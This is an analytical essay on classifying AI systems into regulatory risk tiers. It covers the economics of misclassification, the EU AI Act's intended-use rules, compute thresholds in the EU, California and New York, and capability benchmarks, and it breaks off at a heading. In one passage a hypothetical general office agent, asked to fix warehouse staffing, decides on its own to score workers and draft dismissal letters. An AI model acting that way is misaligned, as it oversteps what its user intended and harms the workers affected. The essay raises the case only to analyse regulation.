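A regulator may not have to settle the classification at once. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Leaving the land alone has an additional value because the owner can still build on it later, whereas an owner who builds can't restore it. Economists call this quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it exists only if there is uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and an opportunity to learn more.

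Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, is irreversible in this sense. Suppose the light tier would allow a developer to publish them, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.8%, and conclusive evidence will arrive after one year of the model's two-year commercial life. Choosing the light tier now costs 1.60 on average, and keeping the model in the heavy tier for both years costs 1.98, so the basic rule favours the light tier. But if the regulator uses the heavy tier for one year and then classifies the model correctly, the average cost falls to 0.99. Because the regulator can wait for the evidence, the threshold for the heavy tier drops from 0.99% to about 0.5%, at least for that year.

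Economists disagree about how much regulators would learn by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and conclude that it should adopt the technology gradually at first and faster later. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if people discover harms only by using AI, faster adoption generally reveals them sooner. In that case, waiting a year costs money and regulators learn little from it.

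Which argument applies depends on the harm. Testers can learn before release whether a model can write attack code, but they are unlikely to foresee all the ways a million office workers will misuse it. Gans's argument is strongest for mistakes that people can notice and correct. It is much weaker for published weights, because the developer can't withdraw the model once someone discovers the harm. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) places the irreversible step earlier, in research, because people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how.

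Waiting has the opposite effect when a product is already in use. In one scenario from a case study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2023), a six-month toxicity test and an eight-year assessment would have reduced expected social costs by $133 billion and $143 billion if their results had been available immediately. But people would remain exposed to the chemical during testing, and that delay would cost $12 billion for the short test and $169 billion for the long assessment. The long assessment was therefore worse than no assessment, even though it was more informative than the short test. Similarly, *Screening Toxic Chemicals* found that the best test for carcinogens may be neither the most accurate nor the cheapest.

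The value of waiting therefore depends on which tier applies in the meantime. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that where AI systems are closely connected and failures can cascade, postponing regulation until information is complete can cost orders of magnitude more than acting early. This supports imposing the heavy tier during the wait. However, the OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible too. A company that closes a research team because of heavy duties may not be able to rebuild it if the regulator later eases them.

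### Catastrophic tails

All these calculations need a figure for the harm that a dangerous system would do, and rare catastrophes can make that figure impossible to determine. Suppose that a dangerous system does harm of 20 in 90% of cases, 200 in 9%, 2,000 in 0.9%, and so on, with each step ten times worse and ten times rarer. Every step adds 18 to the average. Stopping after 11 steps gives an average of 198, almost the same as the 200 in the example, while stopping after 22 gives 396, which cuts p* in half. If the steps continue forever, the average is infinite and p* is zero.

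Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that under some conditions the expected loss has no limit, even for someone who learns from all the available data. He named this result the Dismal Theorem. Past experience leaves too much uncertainty about the damage from events far outside it, so the probabilities of ever-worse outcomes may shrink too slowly to offset the growing losses, a pattern known as a fat tail.

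Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that those conditions are very strong. A fat tail alone isn't enough. If each step in the example were ten times worse but twenty times rarer, the average would settle at 38 and p* at 5%. The theorem also requires that the loss of all consumption be infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, but real societies accept tiny risks when preventing them would be ruinous. Nordhaus added that the theorem doesn't include policies. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they may not affect which policy is best.

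Weitzman (2009) answered an earlier version of these objections in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. Conventional climate models assume that damage at extreme temperatures follows the same simple formula as damage at low ones, and economists chose that formula largely because it was familiar and convenient. Other formulas fit the low-temperature assumptions equally well but imply very different damage at high temperatures. So a modest estimate of catastrophic loss also depends on an assumption that the data can't test.

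Weitzman is persuasive about the estimates, but Nordhaus's argument is more useful for classification. If the loss were treated as infinite, every system with any chance of causing catastrophe would go into the heavy tier, just as under the simple form of minimax regret. A regulator can avoid this by asking how much of the catastrophic harm the heavy tier would prevent. If criminals could steal a model and use it the same way under either tier, that part of the harm would not count in favour of the heavier duties.

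### Who pays for each mistake

The cost table adds everyone's losses together, but different people bear them. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) uses the term "external catastrophe" for a disaster whose victims did little or nothing to cause it, such as the BP oil spill of 2010. Under-classifying an AI model could lead to one. The victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attackers, and no compensation can make up for a death.

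This gives the developer a different threshold from society's. If the developer bears the whole cost of over-classification but only a tenth of the harm from under-classification, its own p* is 2/22, or 9.1%. At any probability between 1% and 9%, even an honest developer would prefer the light tier, while society would be better off with the heavy one. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) similarly concludes that an unregulated market is unlikely to reduce AI's risks as much as society would want. An official who is blamed for disasters but not for delays has the opposite bias, toward the heavy tier.

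Over-classification also harms people who never learn of it. If a safe medical AI model would prevent 100 deaths a year, delaying it for six months results in 50 preventable deaths. At the $9 million per life that Viscusi and Zeckhauser use, the loss is $450 million, which could far exceed the developer's compliance costs. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) discusses the objection, raised by McGinnis and other critics of AI regulation, that regulators would sacrifice large and predictable benefits to avoid speculative harms. The benefits of an untested model are partly speculative too, but a regulator that leaves them out will set p* too low.

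Over-classification will also be the more common mistake, even if the regulator does everything right. Of the 114 systems that the test flagged, 98 were safe. Viscusi and Zeckhauser write that residents who repeatedly evacuate for nothing may ignore the next hurricane warning. Similarly, developers who see that most heavily regulated systems are harmless may stop taking the classification seriously.

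C_over depends partly on how the regulator designs the duties. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends that regulators facing catastrophic risks choose the least costly means of achieving their ends. In the example, reducing C_over from 2 to 0.2 would lower p* to just under 0.1%, and even the most optimistic experts would then accept the heavy tier. If long delays raised C_over to 20, p* would be 9.1%, and even the most pessimistic experts would choose the light tier.

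## Classifying by intended use, and how often it goes wrong

Article 6 of the EU's AI Act separates high-risk AI systems from the rest almost entirely by their intended purpose. Legislators judged the risk once for whole categories of use, so a company that sells a finished AI system in the EU only has to work out whether its product belongs to one of them, without estimating the chance of harm itself.

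The Commission comes closer to a real risk assessment when it adds a use to the list. Article 7 requires a new use to be at least as risky as those already listed (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). The Commission must consider, among other things, how much harm such systems have already done, whether people can opt out, and how easily someone can reverse a bad outcome. An individual provider does none of this and instead needs to know its system's purpose, which is normally much easier to know than how dangerous the system is.

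### How a provider applies Article 6

Providers classify their own systems before putting them on the market, and national authorities can check the result. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

The product safety route covers AI systems that are themselves products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, or that serve as safety components in such products. The product must also require a conformity assessment by an outside body. In a lift, for example, an AI system that stops the doors closing on a passenger is a safety component. One that only shortens waiting times normally isn't, because the Digital Omnibus excluded systems used solely for performance, convenience and similar purposes. The old definition risked making more systems high-risk than their dangers justified, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).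 However, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, so the provider of the waiting-time software still needs to know what could happen if it fails.

The Act can also classify an AI system as high-risk without applying its main high-risk requirements directly. It does this for products in Section B of Annex I. The Omnibus moved machinery to that section, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The EU plans to write corresponding requirements into the safety laws for those products instead.

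The second route is the list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system must match a specific use on the list, not just operate in one of these areas. For example, a program that only checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording falls outside the list because it doesn't recruit or select anyone, according to the European Commission's *Employment*, a web page of worked examples.

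Article 6(3) then exempts systems that match a listed use but pose no significant risk of harm. A provider can claim the exemption under any one of four conditions.

| Condition | Example from recruitment |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's professional licence against an official register |
| It improves the result of completed human work | Finding errors in a recruiter's finished assessment |
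| It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them | Auditing anonymised hiring records for bias |
| It performs a preparatory task | Organising CVs in a database that recruiters can search |

A system that matches a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database, although the Omnibus shortened the entry. A provider that decides its system is outside the list has neither duty. If the provider is mistaken, the authorities may have no record that would help them notice.

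### A shift planner, step by step

Suppose a company sells software that plans shifts for supermarkets. The first version forecasts how many customers will come each hour and works out how many people each store needs. It isn't a safety component, so the product route doesn't apply. Annex III lists systems that allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", but this version uses none of those. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German start-ups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, gives shift planning based on customer flow as an example of a potentially low-risk system.

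The company then adds a feature that assigns shifts based on punctuality, missed shifts and managers' ratings. The best-rated workers get the most important shifts, while others may get fewer hours and less pay. The software now matches the listed use. The Commission gives a nearly identical scheduler as an example of a high-risk system and says that no exemption applies, because the software affects pay and access to work. The exception for profiling would probably lead to the same result, since the software scores each worker's behaviour.

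The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject the two most obvious ways the company might redesign the product to return to the lighter tier.

| Version of the software | Classification |
|---|---|
| Plans staffing from expected customer numbers | Probably low-risk |
| Also assigns workers using punctuality and ratings | High-risk |
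| Does the same, but a manager approves each rota | High-risk, because human review doesn't change the purpose |
| Splits the scoring and the scheduling between two programs | High-risk, because the provider must assess the combination as one system |

Some versions are harder to classify. A planner might need data on which employees have a forklift licence, and it isn't obvious that matching people to jobs by their qualifications counts as using their "characteristics" under the Act. Lawyers also disagree about how broad the category is. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) describes shift-scheduling algorithms in general as presumptively high-risk, while the Commission's example is a scheduler that ranks workers by their behaviour.

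The company can easily apply the rule because it knows which data its software uses, but the change of tier doesn't mean anybody has measured a change in risk. The first version could harm workers badly by giving stores a reason to change their hours at a day's notice, and still be classified as low-risk. The second would be classified as high-risk even if it used punctuality only to break a few ties. Annex III is a reasonable guess about which uses tend to be harmful, but a provider that applies it correctly can still end up in the wrong tier for its system's true risk.

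### How many systems are high-risk

Two studies by related German organisations have tried to count high-risk systems. appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) examined 106 systems and classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. The other 40% were unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been from 18% to 58%. Most of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety. The study used drafts from the Commission, Parliament and Council. Its figures show how difficult those drafts were to apply, but they can't be carried over to the current Article 6 because the wording changed before the Act became law.

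The 2026 study applied the final Act to 628 start-ups and their 2,451 AI uses. Its researchers collected descriptions from the firms' websites, had five language models vote on the classification of each use, and had two people review the results. They could not classify 69 firms. Of the other 559, they put 142 (25.4%) in the high-risk class, 147 (26.3%) in the class with only disclosure duties, and 270 (48.3%) in the low-risk class.

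The appliedAI Institute for Europe compares the 25.4% with the Commission's 2021 forecast that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, and concludes that the forecast does not apply to German start-ups. That conclusion goes too far, because the forecast was a share of applications, whereas the 25.4% is a share of firms, each classified by its riskiest use. The firms had about four uses each on average. If every firm had exactly four and each high-risk firm had only one high-risk use, about 6% of all uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. If all four uses at those firms were high-risk, the share would be about 25%.

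The researchers also did not consider the Article 6(3) exemptions, and this omission can only have made the high-risk share larger. The effect of relying on websites is harder to predict, since companies write them to attract customers and may leave out details that would change the classification. Including the 69 missing firms would put the share between 23% (if none were high-risk) and 34% (if all were). The sample contains only start-ups, many of them in health care and human resources, so even a perfect count would be weak evidence about AI in general.

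The law has also changed since the researchers finished. They expected the Omnibus to move deadlines without altering the classification rules, but the final regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Some of the firms they classed as high-risk through the product route may no longer qualify.

Most of the study's evidence on errors concerns the language models. Their first vote matched the human reviewers' answer for 89.6% of the classified firms. It put 49 of the 270 firms that the reviewers judged low-risk in the high-risk class, but none of the 142 they judged high-risk in a lighter one. The models may still have under-classified some firms, because the reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own and may have been too ready to accept a light classification. No authority or court checked the reviewers' decisions either, so the 89.6% measures agreement more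 than accuracy.

Over-classification could be expensive for firms of this size. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on first-year compliance for one high-risk product. The median start-up in each of the three classes had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million in total, so first-year compliance could take 9% to 22% of that. The estimate predates the final Act, which includes some relief for small companies.

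In one of the 69 failures, a firm sold software that tracks people's movements in video, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it could also identify them. The firm could presumably answer that at once. Another firm sold battery analytics, which could be high-risk if the software performed a safety function in critical infrastructure. That is harder for even the firm to determine, because the answer may depend on who buys the software. An inspector who, like the researchers, had only the firms' websites couldn't answer either question.

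### Whether practitioners can sort their own systems

People inside a company know more about its products, but they still have to apply the law. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) built an online questionnaire that took users through the Act's classification rules and studied its use by 78 practitioners at one global company with more than 100,000 employees. Researchers first watched 11 of them use it to classify real AI projects, and then the other 67 used it alone.

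Of those 67, 21 said they had difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the product safety route, where users had to decide whether any of 20 EU laws covered their product and required an outside assessment. An engineer might know the rules for trains well but not the rules for radio equipment. A familiar term can also mislead, because the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation define "safety component" differently. People who could state clearly what their system was for found the questions easier, while those with unfinished or many-sided products struggled.

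These results concern difficulty and confidence, and don't provide an error rate. The observers in the first phase noticed some wrong answers, for example when participants thought about how someone might misuse a system instead of what it was for. But the study did not check all the classifications against correct ones, and how hard a person found the questions doesn't show whether they reached the right answer. The participants also came from a single company and had a purpose-built tool, which a small firm might not have. Schnitzer and colleagues mention an earlier study by Hanif and colleagues that did focus on accuracy, but it used a draft of the Act.

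Nobody yet knows how often providers misclassify their systems under the final law. To find out, researchers would need a large sample of providers' decisions and an authoritative classification of each system to compare them with. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no enforcement record to provide those classifications.

### What the draft guidelines settle

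The users in that study looked up definitions and examples more than any other help, and the Commission's guidelines should give providers plenty of both. The Act required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026, but it did not release a draft until 19 May. The draft contains more than 130 pages of examples, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), from a compliance software company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have published one by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

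The examples settle many ordinary cases. A system that grades university students is high-risk, while one that marks exercises in an informal language-learning app is not. Software that assesses mortgage applicants is high-risk, but DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that the Commission does not consider premium credit cards an essential service.

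The draft is less helpful on whether a system "materially influences" a decision, which can determine whether an exemption applies. In one of the Commission's examples, software gives each job applicant a risk score and a caseworker formally reviews the result, but the score heavily influences the outcome in practice. A provider with no customers yet can't observe this, so it has to predict whether busy recruiters will read the files or simply follow the scores. DLA Piper expects borderline cases to remain uncertain for this reason.

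### Systems without one purpose

Classification by intended use works poorly for a general-purpose assistant, because the same product can write a birthday poem, rank job applicants and help a judge research the law. Under the draft guidelines, classification depends on how the provider presents the product. If the provider advertises it for a broad range of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the whole system is high-risk. A sentence in the terms of service excluding those uses is not enough if the marketing promotes them. DLA Piper reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and suggests that providers may find it hard to rebut.

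This stops a provider from advertising an assistant to recruiters while ruling out recruitment in the small print. But it also means that two assistants with identical abilities can fall into different tiers because one company wrote narrower instructions and kept its advertising consistent with them. The narrower instructions and advertising may have some effect on how customers behave.

Classification by intended use has the same weakness when a system is misused. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended use. But such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, so it doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. A provider may therefore never have to assess how dangerous the misuse is, because that duty applies only to systems already classified as high-risk.

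The Act covers customers who change a system's purpose. If an employer takes an assistant that wasn't high-risk and turns it into a tool for selecting staff, the employer can legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. This places responsibility on the company that chose the use, but that company may have no access to the training data or the technical documentation. The appliedAI Institute for Europe doubts the assumption that every use has a single intended purpose, since many of the start-ups it examined sell the same product across several industries.

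AI agents, which plan and carry out steps with little supervision, make it even harder to classify a system by intended use before it is sold. The European Commission's draft treats linked agents as one system when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. That works for a recruitment product in which one agent finds candidates and another ranks them, because a developer combined them for that purpose. But a manager might tell a general office agent to "sort out the staffing problem in the warehouse". The agent could reorganise deliveries, or it could decide to score the current workers and draft dismissal letters. The provider had to classify the agent before knowing about this task, and the manager may not have intended a high-risk use either.

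The EU has already gone beyond intended purpose for one kind of harm. Under the Omnibus's new ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images, a provider can break the law even if it intended its image generator for something else. The ban applies if the system's design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Such a rule covers dangers that a statement of purpose leaves out, but somebody has to find out what the system can do and whether its safeguards work. Testers can check an image generator for this one ability fairly easily, but the same test would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose model whose dangerous abilities nobody has yet listed.

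## Classifying by training compute and other stand-ins for risk

A regulator who can't list a general-purpose model's dangerous abilities can still count the operations used to train it, and this training compute is the most common proxy for risk in AI law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by California's governor, compares possible proxies by how early and how easily they can be measured, and whether outsiders can check the result.

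| Proxy | When the developer knows it | Whether an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Yes, with records from whoever runs the computers |
| Company revenue | At the end of each financial year | Yes, from audited accounts |
| Results of capability evaluations | After training | Yes, with access to the model |
| Number of users | After release | With difficulty, especially if anyone can download the model |

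Timing matters because some duties are useless if they come late. A developer that learns only after release that a law covers its model can't change how it handled the training data. Of these measures, training compute can be known earliest. But it can be difficult to verify independently, because a regulator without the data centre's records has to rely on the developer's own figure.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

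A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the model. Meta published N and D for its Llama 3.1 models of July 2024, which fall on both sides of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

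| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Multiple of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 |

For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. Someone who knew only the total parameter count would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

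### How the EU's presumption works

The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk applies only to general-purpose models, so a provider first has to know whether it has one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier draft suggested 10²². The 10²³ threshold is only indicative, and a model below it can still qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

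Suppose a company plans a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Its estimated training compute is 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so the company knows before training that the model will cross the higher threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the company has two weeks from that point to notify the Commission, and the notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it.

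If the company contests the presumption and the Commission accepts the challenge, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the company. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so the challenge doesn't give the company any time in the lighter tier.

A second company, whose model used 8 × 10²⁴ operations, has no duty to notify anyone. The Commission can still designate that model using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, benchmark results and the model's reach. Reach counts as high once the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, points out that the Act doesn't explain how the Commission should weigh the criteria against each other. A provider below the threshold therefore can't easily predict whether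 the Commission will designate its model.

The guidelines also apply a compute test to companies that modify someone else's model. These companies take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold for a model trained from scratch. The test spares thousands of harmless adaptations from paperwork. But fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with little compute, so an adaptation could make a model much more dangerous while staying far below the one-third threshold.

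### The thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Llama 3.1 405B would fall well short of that threshold. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

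The law also bases some duties on company revenue. Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only a "large frontier developer", defined as one that had more than $500 million in revenue with its affiliates in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments.

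New York will apply the same two figures from 1 January 2027, when its amended RAISE Act takes effect. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments replaced the act's compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

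Illinois has joined the two other states that have frontier laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). These state laws may not last, because a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026).

California also requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must aim for simple tests that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify, three qualities that Bommasani and colleagues discuss. It must also keep the definition of a frontier model focused on the frontier of AI development. These instructions don't require the department to check whether models above the threshold are more dangerous than those below it.

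### Capable models below the line

Developers keep getting more capable models from the same compute. In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3 70B and described its performance as similar to that of Llama 3.1 405B. By the formula, the newer model needed about a sixth of the compute, which puts it below the EU threshold that the older model exceeds. The comparison is Meta's own and covers text tasks, so the two models may differ in other ways. Still, if the larger model's abilities justify extra duties, the smaller model's probably do too.

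Compute can also rank models in the wrong order when they fall on the same side of a threshold. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Both probably exceeded 10²⁵, so the EU would have treated them alike. But a regulator that allocated its testers by compute would have started with GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

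Two changes in how developers build models have further weakened training compute as a proxy for risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that early rules relied on pretraining compute, but reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses when it runs have since become more important. California and New York count the compute used for reinforcement learning but not the compute used at run time. For example, the extra run-time compute that raised o3's puzzle score added nothing to its training total.

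Specialised models may stay below general compute thresholds permanently. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 (2025), a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. That works out to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the EU threshold, and a model that writes only DNA would probably not count as general-purpose. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data to reduce the risk of misuse, but the compute rules would not have required this. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Evo 2 would have exceeded by a factor of about 20. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that audit rules could combine a general threshold with separate ones for particular dangers.

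### Harmless models above it

The usual example of the opposite error, regulating low-risk systems too strictly, is hypothetical. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, warn that compute thresholds could catch benign work such as climate modelling. That objection would be strong against a law that relied on compute alone, but it is weak against the AI Act and the two state laws because all three cover only general-purpose models, and a climate model has one purpose.

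A better example is an older general-purpose model. Llama 3.1 405B was among the strongest downloadable models in 2024, and by late 2026 newer ones were far more capable. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so Meta would have a good argument that this model no longer has them. But the presumption still applies until somebody makes that argument and the Commission accepts it. Carey puts the number of models above 10²⁵ at about 25 in 2025, and that number can only grow while the threshold stays the same.

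The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology changes, but no adjustment corrects both errors. Raising it to 10²⁶ would release ageing models from the heavier tier, along with any efficient new model that is dangerous at 5 × 10²⁵. Lowering it to 10²⁴ would cover Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, but also dozens of other models, whether or not anyone had reason to think them dangerous. Carey counts 63 models at that level by the end of 2024.

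Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use compute alone, and that it works best as a first filter, an easy way to find models that deserve a closer look. This is sensible for models above the compute threshold, where the closer look can correct a mistake, but the filter excludes dangerous models below the threshold before anyone examines them. The AI Act relies on the Commission and its scientific panel to find such models, so the filter's effectiveness depends on how much they know about models whose providers had no duty to notify them.

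### What chemicals law shows about crude thresholds

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, has used a similar proxy since 2007. A company may not market a substance without the required data, and the amount of data required depends on how many tonnes of the substance the company makes or imports per year.

| Tonnes a year | Main safety data added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 | Short tests, such as skin irritation, mutations in bacteria, and harm to algae and water fleas |
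| 10 | A 28-day animal study, a screening test for harm to reproduction, and a chemical safety assessment |
| 100 | A 90-day animal study, a study of harm before birth, and long-term tests on aquatic life |
| 1,000 | Further reproductive studies and, in some cases, a cancer study |

These steps are mostly the same whatever the substance's toxicity. Five companies that each make 900 kilograms of a potent poison don't have to register it, even though they make 4.5 tonnes in total. A company that makes 1,000 tonnes of a mild substance needs nearly the full set of studies.

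Tonnage is still a reasonable guide to exposure, which is one part of the risk. The more of a substance companies produce, the more people are likely to come into contact with it, at least among substances with similar uses. REACH bases its steps on this likely exposure and mostly leaves out the hazard. A compute threshold does the reverse, because training compute gives some indication of how powerful a model is but, as Bommasani and colleagues note, doesn't reflect how widely people use it.

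The EU's exceptions to its tonnage thresholds are the clearest evidence of how well tonnage tracks danger. Companies had to register known carcinogens by 2010 even at one tonne a year, a deadline that otherwise applied mainly to substances above 1,000 tonnes. The EU can ban a substance, or require permission for its use, at any tonnage. In 2020 the Commission announced that it would change the data requirements so that regulators could identify all carcinogens at any volume, evidently because it believed the existing requirements missed some.

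These exceptions show that lawmakers didn't trust tonnage alone, but they don't show how often classifying by tonnage gets a substance's risk wrong. Measuring that would require long-term toxicity studies on a large sample of low-volume substances, the same studies the law lets companies skip. AI regulators will have the same difficulty if developers below a compute threshold never have to run dangerous-capability tests. Models in the light tier would then look safe partly because few people had examined them.

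### Measuring the capability itself

American law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory can measure the lead directly. Capability thresholds would ideally rely on a similarly direct measurement of what makes an AI model dangerous. A model that can find and exploit serious software flaws would go into the heavy tier however little compute its developer had used. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with thresholds that match the purpose of the rule, and for a rule against misuse this points to capability tests.

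The main objections to capability thresholds are about testing. Testers need a finished model, so the regulator learns the result late, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability. No test of a model's hacking ability is as settled as a test for lead. Bommasani and colleagues call capability thresholds promising, but leave open which evaluations are trustworthy enough.

Lawmakers also have to choose whether to judge a model against a fixed standard or against other models. The AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a model can drop out of the more heavily regulated tier because its competitors improved, even though it is no safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If progress stopped for a year, new models would no longer meet that definition,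 even if they were as dangerous as the last models that met it.

### Using benchmark scores

Benchmarks would make a capability threshold more practical, because every provider would run the same test and get a score. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts how this might work. One response, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), proposes combining general capability scores with safety benchmarks, which test for specific harmful behaviour. A model with modest general reasoning scores might still help someone plan a cyberattack, and a safety benchmark could reveal this when a general one would not.

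To limit costs, Vanschoren would require the more rigorous and expensive safety tests only for models that reach a set level of general capability or that developers intend for high-risk fields. This would spare small developers a lot of needless testing. But it partly defeats the purpose of the safety benchmarks, because a model with modest general scores and one dangerous skill would skip the expensive tests unless its developer declared a high-risk use. A developer that hadn't noticed the skill would have no reason to declare one.

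The bigger objection is that the tests aren't ready. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations. Many cover very narrow problems, and many use questions written by language models, which can make the results unreliable. Benchmarks for hacking are fairly mature, while those for harmful manipulation are at an early stage. Fixed questions can also miss dangers that their designers didn't foresee, so Vanschoren wants human experts to keep attacking the models as well. If a law set a pass mark now, nobody could yet measure precisely whether a model had reached it.

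### Regulating the company

Some of the most important safeguards apply to a whole company rather than a single model. A developer with poor computer security puts all its models' weights at risk, and one that uses a powerful model internally can cause harm before it releases anything. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should examine the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes decisions. If the law applied to the company, regulators could impose basic duties without waiting for each new model and working out its tier.

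The difficulty is deciding which companies to cover. Bommasani and colleagues advise against ordinary measures such as the number of employees, because small firms can build influential and risky models. They cite DeepSeek, and note that in 2025 even OpenAI and Anthropic were fairly small by some measures. Size could also bring in huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. (Banking law uses size as well, but there a bank's assets are closer to the thing that can go wrong.)

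California avoids the second problem by requiring a company to pass both tests, so a supermarket chain with billions in sales isn't covered unless it trains a frontier model. The same design makes the first problem worse. A start-up that raised $5 billion from investors and trained a model with 10²⁷ operations, but had no sales, would escape the heavier duties until its sales exceeded $500 million in a calendar year. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

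Revenue is a good measure of whether a company can afford to comply, so it makes sense to give small firms simpler forms or more time. But low revenue is a poor reason to treat a firm's model as less dangerous, because an attack using the model does the same harm however little the developer earns.

### Regulating only the uses

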